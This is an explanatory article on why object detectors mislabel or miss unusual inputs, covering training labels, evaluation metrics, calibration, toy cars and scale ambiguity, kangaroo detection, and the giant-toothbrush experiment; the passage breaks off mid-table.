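# Why object detectors fail on unusual inputs: toy cars, objects of the wrong size and other edge cases

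## How an object detector labels an image and scores its answer

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a box around each object it detects, with a class label such as "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Companies and public bodies use detectors to count vehicles, follow the ball in sports footage, watch security cameras and help cars avoid pedestrians. The labels come from a class list, a short set of categories that the developers fix before training. COCO, the collection of labelled photographs researchers most often use to test detectors, has 80 classes, and its predecessor Pascal VOC has 20. In *Towards Open World Object Detection*, Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021) contrast these numbers with the unlimited variety of objects in the world.

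A detector learns from such a collection, whose mix of objects, views and scenes is called the training distribution. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that rarely or never appears in that mix, such as a hand-sized toy car, a bus photographed from directly above, or an animal missing from the class list. A detector may mislabel such an input or return nothing, and a wrong label can score as high as a correct one.

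Detection is harder to grade than image classification. A classifier gives one label to the whole image, so a test on 1,000 images produces 1,000 answers, each right or wrong and each with a score. A detector can return no boxes for an image, or hundreds. An object it misses has no score, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, and these missing scores affect nearly every measure of a detector's reliability.

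### From photograph to boxes

In this example, a street photograph of 640 by 480 pixels shows four cars (one half hidden by a hedge), a woman on the pavement, a bicycle far down the road and a wheeled rubbish bin. The detector is Faster R-CNN, a 2015 design that researchers still use as a reference, trained on COCO. COCO's class list includes car, person and bicycle, but not rubbish bin. *Why Object Detectors Fail*, by Miller, Goode and colleagues, traces how such a detector can lose an object at each step.

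A neural network first turns the pixels into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that describe the edges, textures and shapes around each spot in the image. A second network then lays a dense grid of template boxes over these maps. It gives each template an "objectness" score, an estimate of whether the spot holds an object of any kind, and adjusts the template's borders. For an image of this size, Faster R-CNN keeps the best 1,000 boxes as candidates. If none of them covers the distant bicycle, the detector misses it, because the later steps work only on candidates.

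Each candidate then goes through two small networks. One adjusts the borders to fit the object more tightly. The other produces a score for each of the 80 classes and one for "background", and in Faster R-CNN these 81 scores add up to 1. Many later detectors run a separate yes-or-no test for each class, according to *Beyond Classification* (2023), so "car" and "truck" can both score high on the same box. Neither method has an option for "some other object", so the rubbish bin must be labelled as one of the 80 classes or as background.

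By now several boxes surround each car. A procedure called non-maximum suppression compares boxes that have the same label and overlap heavily, keeps the one with the highest score and deletes the rest. It relies on the best-placed box also having the best score. When a badly placed box scores higher, the procedure deletes the good one. The detector also discards every box whose score lies below a threshold, which Miller and colleagues set at 0.3. With invented but plausible scores, the street photograph might end like this:

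| In the photograph | Best score for a listed class | Output at a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars in plain view | car 0.96, car 0.91, car 0.62 | three boxes, "car" |
| Woman on the pavement | person 0.88 | one box, "person" |
| Half-hidden car | car 0.22 | nothing |
| Distant bicycle | none, since no candidate covered it | nothing |
| Rubbish bin | suitcase 0.41 | one box, "suitcase" |

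Someone who reads only this output cannot tell the half-hidden car from an empty stretch of kerb. A detector gives no probability that an area without a box is empty, so *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) concludes that there is no probability to correct or rescale.

Developers usually choose the threshold using familiar data. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes the common practice of picking the value that gives the best accuracy on test images from the training distribution. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two methods that tune a separate threshold for each class in this way and then use those thresholds in changed conditions. Neither method guarantees a particular rate of misses in the new conditions.

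### Detector families

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector that proposes candidate boxes and then classifies them. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a family of one-stage detectors, which run faster because they predict boxes and classes together in a single pass. Transformer detectors, beginning with DETR in 2020, relate distant parts of the image to one another and produce a set of predictions without a separate step to remove duplicates. Open-vocabulary detectors take the categories to look for as text when they run.

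All but the oldest of these designs have current versions in 2026. Ultralytics, the company behind several generations of YOLO, presented the latest in June. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that returns at most 300 boxes per image and skips non-maximum suppression by default. It also has an open-vocabulary version, YOLOE-26. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) claim that their transformer detector is the first real-time model to pass 60 points on COCO's accuracy scale of 0 to 100. Faster R-CNN is slower and less accurate than newer detectors, but researchers still include it in comparisons, and much of the evidence about unusual inputs comes from tests of it.

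### What training rewards

Before training, annotators draw a box around each listed object in each photograph and name its class. The training program then runs the detector on these photographs, measures how much its output differs from the annotations, and slightly changes the network's internal numbers to reduce the difference. These changes raise the "car" score of a candidate box that overlaps a labelled car and move its borders closer to the annotator's box, and they raise the "background" score of a candidate that overlaps no labelled box.

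The second rule treats an empty patch of road and an unlabelled object the same way. Rubbish bins appear in many street photographs, and each one in the training set counts as background. Joseph and colleagues stress that unknown objects, those whose category is not on the class list, are therefore a different problem for detectors than for classifiers, because many of them have already appeared in training, where the detector was taught to ignore them.

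The same thing happens to listed objects that the annotators left out. *Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals* (2022) gives the example of a group of people in which annotators boxed only a few, so training pushes the detector to label some people "person" and their neighbours "background". To measure how many objects are missing, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had crowd workers mark every visible object in four well-known collections, with at least 11 people judging the class of each one. On COCO's 5,000 validation images, the count rose 40%, from 36,781 objects to 51,487. On KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, it rose 60%, partly because the new count includes regions KITTI's makers had marked "don't care".

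These numbers are large in good part because they include small objects. Penquitt and colleagues found 16,219 objects missing from COCO's original labels, but only 2,685 of them were at least 40 pixels high and belonged to a class the annotators largely agreed on. The original annotators had boxed most large, clear objects. If the training images resemble the validation images in this respect, which seems likely, the contradictory lessons mainly concern objects that are small, crowded or partly covered.

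YOLO detectors learn at the points of a grid laid over the image. Jocher and colleagues explain that a labelled object narrower than the grid spacing may contain no grid point, in which case the detector learns nothing from it about class or position. YOLO26 works around this by enlarging a tiny object's box while matching it to grid points, then using the true box for the rest of the calculation.

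### Counting right and wrong boxes

A predicted box rarely matches an annotator's box exactly, so evaluators measure their overlap with intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the annotator's box around a car is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 25 pixels further to the right. The shared area is 75 × 50 = 3,750 square pixels, the total is 5,000 + 5,000 − 3,750 = 6,250, and the IoU is 0.6. This box counts as correct under the usual threshold of 0.5 but not under a stricter one of 0.75.

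A true positive is a box that has the right label and overlaps enough with an object not already matched to another box. Any other box is a false positive. A labelled object without a matching box is a false negative. Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found.

The street photograph contains six listed objects: four cars, a person and a bicycle. The detector returned five boxes, of which four were correct, assuming that each overlaps its object well enough. The fifth, "suitcase", is a false positive, and the half-hidden car and the bicycle, which the detector missed, are false negatives. Precision is 4/5, or 0.80, and recall is 4/6, or 0.67. Raising the threshold to 0.5 removes the suitcase, which raises precision to 1.00 and leaves recall unchanged. Lowering it to 0.2 adds the half-hidden car, which raises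 recall to 5/6, or 0.83. If it also adds a shadow labelled "dog" and an awning labelled "umbrella", precision falls to 5/8, or 0.63.

Mean average precision (mAP) summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds. For each class, evaluators sort the boxes from highest to lowest score, calculate precision and recall after each one, and take the area under the precision-recall curve. The mAP is the mean of these areas over all classes. COCO's version also averages over IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. By this measure, the five sizes of YOLO26 score from 40.9 to 57.5 on COCO, according to their makers.

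Two properties of mAP matter for unusual inputs. First, it depends on the order of the scores, not on the user's score threshold. In the street photograph, all four cars received a "car" box and nothing else did, so the average precision for cars is 1.0 at an IoU requirement of 0.5, even though a user with a score threshold of 0.3 would not see one of them. Second, mAP does not penalise a detector for missing an unknown object. The rubbish bin can lower mAP only because the detector labelled it a suitcase.

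### What a score of 0.9 should mean

A detector's confidence score can be read as a probability only if the detector is calibrated. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2020) defines calibration through precision, the share of detections that are correct. If 100 detections all score 0.9 and 90 of them are correct, the detector is calibrated at that score. If only 60 are correct, it is overconfident, and someone who relies on the score will expect 10 errors and get 40.

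Researchers use the expected calibration error to summarise how closely a detector's scores match its precision. They sort its detections into bins by score, find the gap between average score and precision in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of detections. For example, if 60 of 100 detections scored at 0.9 are correct, and 50 of another 100 scored at 0.5 are correct, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, and the expected calibration error is 0.15.

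Such an average can hide larger errors in parts of the image. In one detector that Küppers and colleagues tested on COCO, the calibration error grew towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping into the road first appears. Calibration also covers only the boxes that a detector returns, so a detector that misses half of all pedestrians can still be perfectly calibrated on the half it finds.

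The figure "90 out of 100" describes a particular collection of images. Developers can correct the scores after training by using data with known answers, but the correction is supported only for similar data. Ordinary training does not require low scores for objects unlike any in the collection, which is one reason their scores can stay high.

### What a held-out test set leaves out

Developers normally set aside part of their collection before training and test the detector on that part. This test catches a detector that has only memorised its training photographs, but it cannot detect what the collection lacks, because both parts come from the same cameras, kinds of place and annotators. If the collection contains no toy cars, neither does the test set, and the mAP is the same whether the detector would get every toy car right or every one wrong. The test also measures little about rare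 objects. If an object appears in one photograph in 10,000, a test set of 5,000 will contain, on average, 0.5 photographs of it.

Miller and colleagues took a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO and counted the labelled objects for which it returned no correct box. The share was 28.8% on COCO's own validation images and 52.7% on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed at random rotations, viewpoints and backgrounds, even though the test used only classes that COCO also contains. For RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, the share rose from 32.7% to 45.4%. The two tests did not cover the same set of classes, so the figures don't isolate the effect of rotation and background. However, ObjectNet shows one prominent object per picture, while COCO has many small ones, which should have made ObjectNet easier. The same Faster R-CNN failed on only 11.5% of objects in Pascal VOC, so an unfamiliar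 collection is not always harder.

A held-out set also contains the annotators' omissions. When Penquitt and colleagues scored detectors against their fuller labels for KITTI, RT-DETR, a transformer detector trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of its apparent false positives were real objects missing from the original labels. Some of RT-DETR's fall comes from the "don't care" regions, which the original labels marked to be ignored. But much of its large lead on the original test came from matching the habits of one set of annotators.

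Years of competition on a single benchmark, COCO, may add to the problem. In support of a rival product, Robinson and colleagues argue that developers have fitted network designs and training schedules to COCO, and they report that YOLOv8, a widely used detector from 2023, adapts poorly to image collections that differ from COCO.

### Four situations behind the term "edge case"

Engineers call a rare input that they did not plan for or test an edge case. The term covers four situations with different causes.

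A detector can have the right label for an object with an unusual form, like a car under a fitted cover or a chair shaped like a hand, but few or none of the training examples for that label looked like this object.

An ordinary object can look unfamiliar when it is seen from above, upside down, very far away or very close. Some of the resulting errors come from geometric limits on the boxes a detector can draw. Jocher and colleagues calculate that the YOLO versions from YOLOv8 to YOLO11 cannot draw a box wider than about 960 pixels, so in an image 1,280 pixels across, the box may cut off part of a lorry that fills the frame.

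An ordinary object in an ordinary view can also appear in an unusual scene, such as a boat on a trailer in a supermarket car park. The scene can affect the label because a candidate box includes some of the surroundings, and the features inside the box can also reflect parts of the image outside it.

Finally, unknown objects have no correct label on the detector's list. Montoya and colleagues distinguish between cases where the detector gives such an object a listed label with a score above the threshold and cases where it ignores the object. Detectors often ignore unknown objects. A Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes returned no box for 59% of the images in one test set meant to contain only unknown objects. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) adds a distinction between objects that were present in training as background, such as a rubbish bin,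 which training can teach the detector to ignore, and objects that were never there, such as a machine built after the photographs were taken.

Training on more varied photographs of cars can help a detector with unusual cars, angles and places, but an unknown object requires a longer class list or some way of declining to answer. Real inputs often combine these situations. ObjectNet, for example, changes rotation, viewpoint and background all at once. Whether a toy car is an unusual car or an unknown object depends on whether the annotators counted toys as cars.

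## Toy cars labelled as cars

A camera records the direction light comes from, but not how far it has travelled. A small object near the lens can therefore cover the same pixels as a large one far away, and a detector working from one photograph cannot directly measure the size of either. Toy cars are a clear example, because their makers copy the shape of a real car and change little except its scale.

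For an object seen square-on, the relation is

width in pixels = focal length × real width / distance

The focal length, here also in pixels, describes how strongly the lens magnifies. If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a car 4.5 m long stands side-on 32 m away, the car spans 1,000 × 4.5 / 32 = 141 pixels. A model of the car at 1:64, a common toy scale, is 7 cm long and also spans about 141 pixels from half a metre away. The wheels, doors and windows shrink in the same proportion, so they also line up in the two images.

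The image gives only the left-hand side of the formula. The real width and distance are unknown, and any pair with the right ratio fits. The same 141 pixels could come from a child's pedal car 1.1 m long and just under 8 m away.

### Clues in the rest of the photograph

On flat ground, distance also determines how far below the horizon an object's wheels appear:

pixels below the horizon = focal length × camera height / distance

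In an image from a level camera 1.5 m above the road, the wheels of the car at 32 m are about 47 pixels below the horizon. If the toy stands on a desk and the camera is 30 cm above the desktop, the toy's wheels are 600 pixels below the horizon, and the camera looks down on the roof as steeply as it would on the real car from a height of 19 m. People who photograph models know to remove this clue by lowering the camera. With the lens 2.3 cm above the desk, the toy, its distance and the camera height are all 1/64 of the real ones, so the wheels are again 47 pixels below the horizon.

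Background blur is harder to fake. When a lens with an opening 2 mm wide focuses on the toy, a point in the far background spreads over about 4 pixels (1,000 × 0.002 / 0.5). When it focuses on the real car, the same point spreads over 0.06 pixels, which is too little to see. Surface detail also helps, because each pixel covers about 3 cm of the real car but only half a millimetre of the toy, so the grain of the desk may show. If there is a mug or a hand beside the toy, anyone who knows how big mugs and hands are can judge the toy's size.

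*How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) lists such clues from research on human vision. The list also includes converging parallel lines, shading, haze over several kilometres, and overlap, which shows which of two objects is nearer but not by how much.

A detector learns to use these clues only if they bring its output closer to the annotations. If the training photographs contain no toys, using blur and desktops to separate toy cars from real ones doesn't improve its output. If they contain a few toys that the annotators labelled "car", treating toys differently makes its output worse. Telling them apart helps only when the annotators left the toys unlabelled or gave them another label, and it helps little if there are five toys among 10,000 cars. Annotators can deliberately make such a distinction matter in training by adding a label for it. *Towards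 Reflected Object Detection* (2024) describes a dataset of ten household categories in which each object has a box, a class and a label of "real" or "reflected". A detector trained on it has to find evidence of a mirror to get the last label right. Annotators could label objects "real" or "toy" in the same way.

Even a network trained only to estimate distance may not use an object's size in the image as a clue. Van Dijk and de Croon tested MonoDepth, a network trained on the KITTI driving scenes to estimate the distance of every point in a single image. They cut out cars and other objects, pasted them into empty places in other KITTI images, and simulated greater distances by changing each object's size, its vertical position or both. The estimates were close to correct when they changed both, and slightly too far and more scattered when they changed only the position. Changing only the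 size did not affect the estimated distance at all.

Most cars in KITTI are similar in real size, so their size in the image would have been a good guide to distance. The network had instead learned to rely on the point where the object meets the road, which was apparently enough for its training images. Van Dijk and de Croon acknowledge that this is one network trained on one dataset, but the result is a reason not to assume that a detector uses the mug beside the toy just because a person would.

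### Why detectors tolerate changes in pixel size

With the camera described above, a real car spans 900 pixels at 5 m and 45 pixels at 100 m, and developers want a detector to label both "car". Singh and Davis (2017) report in *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection* that in COCO, a dataset of ordinary photographs, the smallest tenth of objects measure about 2.4% of the image's size and the largest tenth about 47%, a nearly 20-fold difference.

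Developers deal with this range partly through random resizing, in which the training program enlarges or shrinks each photograph and its annotated boxes before the detector processes the image. A car 141 pixels wide might appear at 70 pixels in one round and 282 in another, always with the label "car".

Many detectors also have a feature pyramid, a stack of feature maps that runs from fine to coarse. Small objects are easier to find in the fine maps and large ones in the coarse maps, which draw on a wider area of the image. When Faster R-CNN has a pyramid, it takes each candidate's features from a map suited to the candidate's size and resamples them to a fixed-size grid. One classifier then handles all the candidates, receiving a distant car and a car that fills half the frame in the same format.

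Randomly resizing holiday photographs during training loses little information about real size, because pixel width alone never revealed it. With a fixed camera, pixel width can reveal the real size of an object at a known position. At a car park barrier 5 m from the lens, real cars span about 900 pixels and a toy on the ground spans 14. A detector trained only on that camera's images could learn that a 14-pixel car at the barrier is impossible. Random resizing makes this harder to learn, because enlarging an image has the same effect on pixel widths as using a longer focal length. Resizing preserves proportions, such as the toy's width relative to a nearby mug's, but the label stays the same at every size, so the detector gains little in training from computing them.

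The tolerance extends only about as far as the sizes used in training. Singh and Davis first tested this with an image classifier. They shrank photographs to between 48 and 128 pixels a side, then enlarged them to the 224 pixels the network expected. The more detail the shrinking removed, the further accuracy fell. Further training on the enlarged, blurry images improved the classifier, which then outperformed a separate network built for small images.

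They then trained versions of one detector on COCO in different ways and tested all of them on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, in enlarged images.

| Training method | mAP on small objects |
|---|---|
| All objects, images enlarged to a short side of 800 pixels | 19.6 |
| All objects, short side of 1,400 pixels, as in the test | 19.9 |
| Only objects under 80 pixels, short side of 1,400 pixels | 16.4 |
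| All objects, image size varied | 19.5 |
| All objects, each used only at suitable sizes | 21.4 |

Training at the test resolution helped very little. Singh and Davis attribute this to the larger objects, which enlarging the images had made too big to classify correctly. Leaving those objects out made the results worse, because the detector lost about 30% of its examples and the variety of shapes and poses they contained. Varying the image size did no better than the first method, since it produced both extremely small and extremely large objects. The best method, SNIP, also used each image at several sizes, but trained on an object only when it was close to the size at which the network had first learned its features.

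Singh and Davis also doubted that feature pyramids were enough for very small objects. An object 25 pixels wide is still only 50 pixels wide after doubling, far smaller than the 224-pixel images that such networks usually train on first. A later paper on the same method, *Scale Normalized Image Pyramids with AutoFocus for Object Detection* (2021), reports that SNIP improved results by 3.3% compared with training and testing at one size, and by 1.9% compared with testing at several sizes. These figures come from old detectors and do not describe current ones, but YOLO26 still needs a special rule to learn from tiny objects.

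At half a metre, the 1:64 toy is well inside the usual size range. At 2 m it spans 35 pixels and is still about the size of many labelled objects in COCO. At 5 m it spans 14 pixels, and at 5 cm it would span 1,400 pixels and probably be out of focus. A detector is therefore most likely to label it as a car at the distances from which people usually photograph toys.

### Whether "car" is the wrong label

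People often call a toy car a car. Whether a detector is wrong to do the same depends on the labelling rule, and the creators of image datasets have written different rules for different purposes.

To cover common objects, *Microsoft COCO* (2014) scored candidate categories by how often they occur, how useful they are and how much they differ from one another, and dropped those for which 5,000 examples were hard to find. The resulting class list includes both "bear" and "teddy bear" but no "toy car". An annotator who finds a toy car can label it "car" or leave it as background.

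Such choices lead to inconsistent labels. *RePOPE* (2025) rechecked the 500 images behind POPE, which tests whether AI models can tell if an object is in a picture and takes its answers from COCO's annotations. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. The disputed cases included teddy bears counted as bears and airport vehicles counted as cars, where the answer depends on how the category is defined. COCO's labels also omit real vehicles, and the recount by Penquitt and colleagues raised the number of motorcycles by 35%. A "car" box that counts as a false positive on COCO may therefore surround a toy or an unlabelled real car.

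Open Images, a Google collection with boxes for 600 classes, labels what an object looks like separately from whether it is real. Its annotators give a statue of a person the class "person" and then mark it as a depiction, which *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) defines as an object "such as a cartoon, drawing, or statue". Depictions make up 5.45% of the boxes in the training images, and developers can keep or remove them depending on the detector's purpose. The definition does not mention toys, so annotators have to decide whether a model car counts as a depiction. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) presents a collection of photographs that mislead detectors. Its annotators excluded any object that was a drawing or a picture on a billboard.

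Annotators label driving datasets to suit the needs of the vehicle. In EuroCity Persons, a dataset of pedestrians and riders in European cities, they put separate tags on reflections and on depictions such as large posters, according to *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018). If they doubted that something was a person, they marked the area to be ignored, so that detections there would not affect a detector's score. A person on a poster will not step into the road, but a detector that misses real pedestrians because they resemble posters would be dangerous. Separate tags let developers study this error separately from the error of mistaking posters for people.

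A dataset's purpose can even exclude real cars from its labels. *ROAD* (2021), another driving dataset, labels vehicles that are moving, indicating, waiting at lights or stopped with hazard lights on. It omits parked cars as irrelevant to the vehicle's decisions, so a detector that correctly finds one is marked as having made a false positive. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) defines a traffic sign as one that a state or city authority has installed to inform road users. An identical sign on a pub wall does not qualify, so the sign's appearance alone cannot determine its label.

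Nearmap, which sells aerial images and data derived from them, includes size in its definition of a car. Its class *810 05 car* covers any four-wheeled vehicle "roughly the size of a car", which rules out toys. It also excludes rusted cars that can no longer be driven, although most people would still call a full-sized wreck a car. A search found no similar rule about toy vehicles in a driving dataset.

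Labelling the toy car on the desk as a car is thus a false positive for a company that counts parked vehicles, but a correct detection for someone searching family photographs for a child's toy. An emergency braking system can ignore a 7 cm model in the gutter, but a pedal car is big enough to have a child in it, so ignoring every toy would be worse than labelling the pedal car as a car.

### Toys that detectors miss, and the missing error rate

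Some users want the detector to find toys, and for them the risk is that it misses some. A toy bus with painted eyes, fat wheels and no windows looks less like a real bus than an accurate scale model does. Its score for "bus" may fall below the threshold, especially if annotators left toys unlabelled in the training images, and a robot that tidies a playroom would then drive past it.

That user can fix this by including toys in the training data under the labels they should receive. *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations* (2018) describes a set of videos of hand-held objects, with 30 objects in each of 12 categories. The categories include "giraffe" and "helicopter", so a toy giraffe is a correct example of a giraffe. In a first trial, the researchers took Inception v3, a classifier already trained on 1.2 million ordinary photographs, and retrained only its last layer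 on the new categories. This keeps the visual features the network has learned and changes which labels they lead to.

*What can we learn about CNNs* (2015) describes a much larger collection of photographs of Micro Machines, a brand of miniature toys. The collection's makers placed each toy on a turntable and photographed it at 8 rotations with 11 cameras, under 5 kinds of lighting and at 3 focus settings. This gives 1,320 images of each toy for every background, and more than 20 million in all.

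Despite these collections, a search found no published measurement of how often detectors label toy vehicles as real ones. The formula shows that the confusion is possible, and the way developers train detectors makes it likely, but neither gives a rate. Counting the toys that receive a "car" box would be easy, but researchers would also have to match toys and real cars for pixel size and viewing angle, vary the backgrounds, and state in advance whether "car" counts as a correct label for a toy. A figure from scale models would not apply to plastic toys with painted eyes.

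### Measuring the real size

Someone who wants only full-sized cars can try to supply the missing distance. Rearranging the formula gives

real width = width in pixels × distance / focal length

so a 141-pixel outline half a metre away must belong to something 7 cm long.

Size checks are older than today's detectors. *DeepFruits* (Sa, Ge and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier apple-counting system that used the average size of an apple to delete mistaken detections and split regions that might contain several fruits. The check suits an orchard, where ripe apples differ little in size.

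A stereo camera estimates distance using two lenses side by side. The nearer an object is, the more its position shifts between the two images. The shift in pixels equals focal length × lens separation / distance. With lenses 12 cm apart, the toy at half a metre shifts by 240 pixels and the car at 32 m by 3.75. An error of one pixel hardly affects the toy's estimated distance. For the car, it changes the estimated distance to 25 m or 44 m and the estimated length to 3.6 m or 6.1 m. These estimates are crude, but both lengths are still far greater than the toy's 7 cm. The check becomes unreliable for large toys far away. At 80 m the shift is only 1.5 pixels, and a one-pixel error can make a 1.3 m pedal car seem longer than a small city car.

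Stereo cameras can also help check detectors. The system in *Failing to Learn* (2017) compares a detector's results between the two cameras and over successive frames, and flags places where an object should have appeared but did not. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.93 on synthetic driving images and 0.94 on KITTI with one of the detectors tested. It was not built to catch false positives, which include toys mistaken for cars. Its developers planned to address those in future work by adding laser measurements.

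Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so it gives positions directly in metres. A detector that uses these points can tell a 7 cm object from a 4.5 m one without having to estimate scale, but it still makes mistakes about shape. *FFAM* (2024) presents a way to show which laser points influenced a detection. In its analysis, the point patterns behind false positives resembled those behind correct detections, but were about a third as dense and had more stray points around them. Cars made up about 84% of correct detections and 57% of false ones, so car detections were less likely to be false than pedestrian or cyclist detections.

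Measuring size also doesn't help with mirrors. A car's reflection in a shop window appears as far behind the glass as the real car is in front of it. The length calculated from a stereo camera's measurement of the distance to the reflection is therefore correct for the real car, 4.5 m, even though there is no car where the reflection appears.

An ordinary camera at a known height can estimate size from the ground. Combining the two formulas removes both the focal length and the distance:

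real height = camera height × height in pixels / pixels from the horizon to the ground contact

This works on a flat road if the horizon's position is known, and it tolerates some errors. For example, if the software is set for a camera 1.5 m above the surface, but the camera is really 30 cm above a desk, it overestimates every size fivefold. The software then estimates that the toy is 35 cm long, which is still far too short for a car.

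Errors in the camera's angle matter more for distant objects. If braking tips the front of a vehicle down by one degree, the image shifts by about 17 pixels. For the car whose wheels should be 47 pixels below the horizon, an uncorrected shift of that size changes the estimated distance from 32 m to 23 m or 51 m, depending on the direction of the shift. MonoDepth corrected for only part of such shifts. When van Dijk and de Croon cropped images at different heights to imitate a tilting camera, the horizon in MonoDepth's estimates moved by about 71% of the true amount.

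The method also needs a visible point of contact with the ground. MonoDepth often failed to detect a fridge or a dog pasted into a street scene and treated the area as flat road. When van Dijk and de Croon painted a dark shadow under each object, like the shadow under most cars in KITTI, the network detected both, though it cut the fridge off at the gap between its two doors.

Volvo had trouble detecting kangaroos, which leave the ground when they hop. In 2015 it sent a team to the Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve near Canberra to film them for a system that would brake for them automatically. The company had already studied moose, reindeer and cows in Sweden. It described kangaroos as smaller and more erratic, and said they were involved in more than 20,000 collisions a year on Australian roads. After 18 months of research it still had no reliable way to detect them, according to the World Economic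 Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017). David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, said that a kangaroo looked further away in mid-air and closer when it landed. According to the magazine Entrepreneur, this happened because Volvo's cars used the ground to judge distance.

The ground-contact formula produces this effect. Suppose the camera is 1.5 m above the road and a kangaroo is 30 m away. While its feet are on the road, they appear 50 pixels below the horizon and the distance estimate is correct. At the top of a hop, its feet are half a metre up and appear only 33 pixels below the horizon, so the formula gives 45 m. The estimated size also grows by half, so a 1.5 m tall kangaroo is estimated to be 2.25 m tall. If the software used size to reject implausible detections, it might reject the kangaroo in mid-hop and accept it again on landing.

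This calculation fits Pickett's description but does not prove that Volvo's software worked this way. The system was still in development, and the press accounts give no error rate. Its grille radar could also measure distance without reference to the ground, and neither account explains why the radar did not solve the problem.

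## Objects that do not fit their scene: the giant toothbrush and the elephant in the room

People can notice that an object is the wrong size without measuring its distance. If a toothbrush looks as long as a bath, they can tell that something is odd by comparing it with the bath, the sink and the tiles. This information is called scene context. It includes everything in an image, apart from the object itself, that helps to identify the object: the kind of place, the other objects, where things usually stand, and their relative sizes. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review of the field, traces the idea of relative size to a 1982 study by the psychologist Irving Biederman, who called it "familiar size".

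Two experiments from 2017 and 2018 seem to give conflicting evidence about whether detectors use scene context. In the first, enlarging a toothbrush to several times its proper size made people miss it but did not lower the scores of three detectors. In the second, pasting an elephant into a photograph of a living room made a detector miss or relabel objects elsewhere in the picture.

### Searching for a giant toothbrush

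*Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes* (Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues, 2017) describes a search experiment with 60 students in California. Each trial began with a word such as "toothbrush". The student had one second to look for that object in a computer-generated scene, then rated on a ten-point scale how sure they were that it was present or absent. There were 42 scenes and 14 target objects, and each target appeared in three scenes in different colours and from different angles. The students knew that half the images contained the target, but nobody told them that its size might be unusual.

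The images with a target came in three versions. In the normal version, the target was its proper size. In the mis-scaled version, it was three to four times larger, in the same place, and the rest of the scene was unchanged. For the control version, the researchers enlarged and cropped the whole image, so the toothbrush covered as many pixels as the giant one but was still the right size relative to the sink.

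A bigger target should be easier to see, yet the students missed the giant ones more often. Eckstein and colleagues measured this with an index of detectability, d′, which describes how well someone separates images that contain the target from images that don't:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. The students' d′ was 2.09 for normal targets and 1.68 for giant ones. Both values use the false-alarm rate from the same target-free images, so they differ only because the students found a smaller share of the giant targets. If that rate were 14%, for example, the students would have found 84% of the normal targets and 73% of the giant ones.

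Even when an eye tracker showed that the students had looked straight at the target, they missed 12% of the normal targets and 24% of the giant ones. They found the target almost every time in the cropped control version, so its size in pixels was not the problem, although cropping also left fewer other objects to search through. To check that the computer-generated objects were recognisable, the researchers showed them alone on a grey background to another 105 people. For 30 of the 42 objects, more than 80% of these people gave the correct name. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only those 30, the miss rates were 16% for normal targets and 29% for giant ones.

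The disadvantage persisted through five blocks of seven trials and shrank in the last block, which suggests that the students had started to expect odd sizes.

### The same scenes shown to detectors

Eckstein and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a similar two-stage detector called R-FCN, and an early version of YOLO, all trained on COCO. Only three of the 14 targets (toothbrush, parking meter and computer mouse) were COCO classes. This left 12 images from the experiment, to which the researchers added 31 computer-generated scenes that the students had not seen. For each image, they took the highest score for the correct class among the candidate boxes that overlapped the target, then averaged these scores. The averages did not fall when the target was giant.

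This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. An average score does not show how many objects a detector would find at a given threshold. Enlarging the target also makes its size wrong while giving the detector more pixels, which usually help and could hide a loss caused by the wrong size. The control version separates these two effects for people, but the paper gives no detector scores for it.

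Because the detectors did not account for size, they made mistakes in ordinary photographs. Faster R-CNN labelled a computer keyboard "cell phone" with a score of 0.5. A hand lay beside the keyboard, as one often does beside a phone, but the keyboard was about five times larger than the hand. Eckstein and colleagues showed ten photographs to another 60 people. In five, a red box surrounded an object that Faster R-CNN had labelled correctly, and in the other five it surrounded an object of the wrong size that the detector had mistaken for the target. Viewers had one second to decide whether the box contained the named object, and they rarely agreed with the detector's mistaken labels.

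The test shows that people can reject objects that Faster R-CNN accepts. It does not measure how often the detector makes such mistakes, because the researchers picked those five to illustrate their argument.

### What expected size gains and what it costs

Eckstein and colleagues think that people miss giant objects as a side effect of a useful strategy. The brain favours objects of a likely size, which lets it quickly discard lookalikes. The strategy can be written in terms of odds, where a probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1 and a probability of 0.98 is odds of 49 to 1:

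final odds = odds from appearance × size factor

The size factor compares how often a real phone would look this large in this scene with how often something else would. Suppose appearance alone gives the keyboard a probability of 0.5 of being a phone, and gives a giant toothbrush a probability of 0.98 of being a toothbrush. With invented size factors, the results are:

| Size factor | Keyboard is a phone | Giant toothbrush is a toothbrush |
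|---|---|---|
| 1 (size ignored) | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 1/10 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

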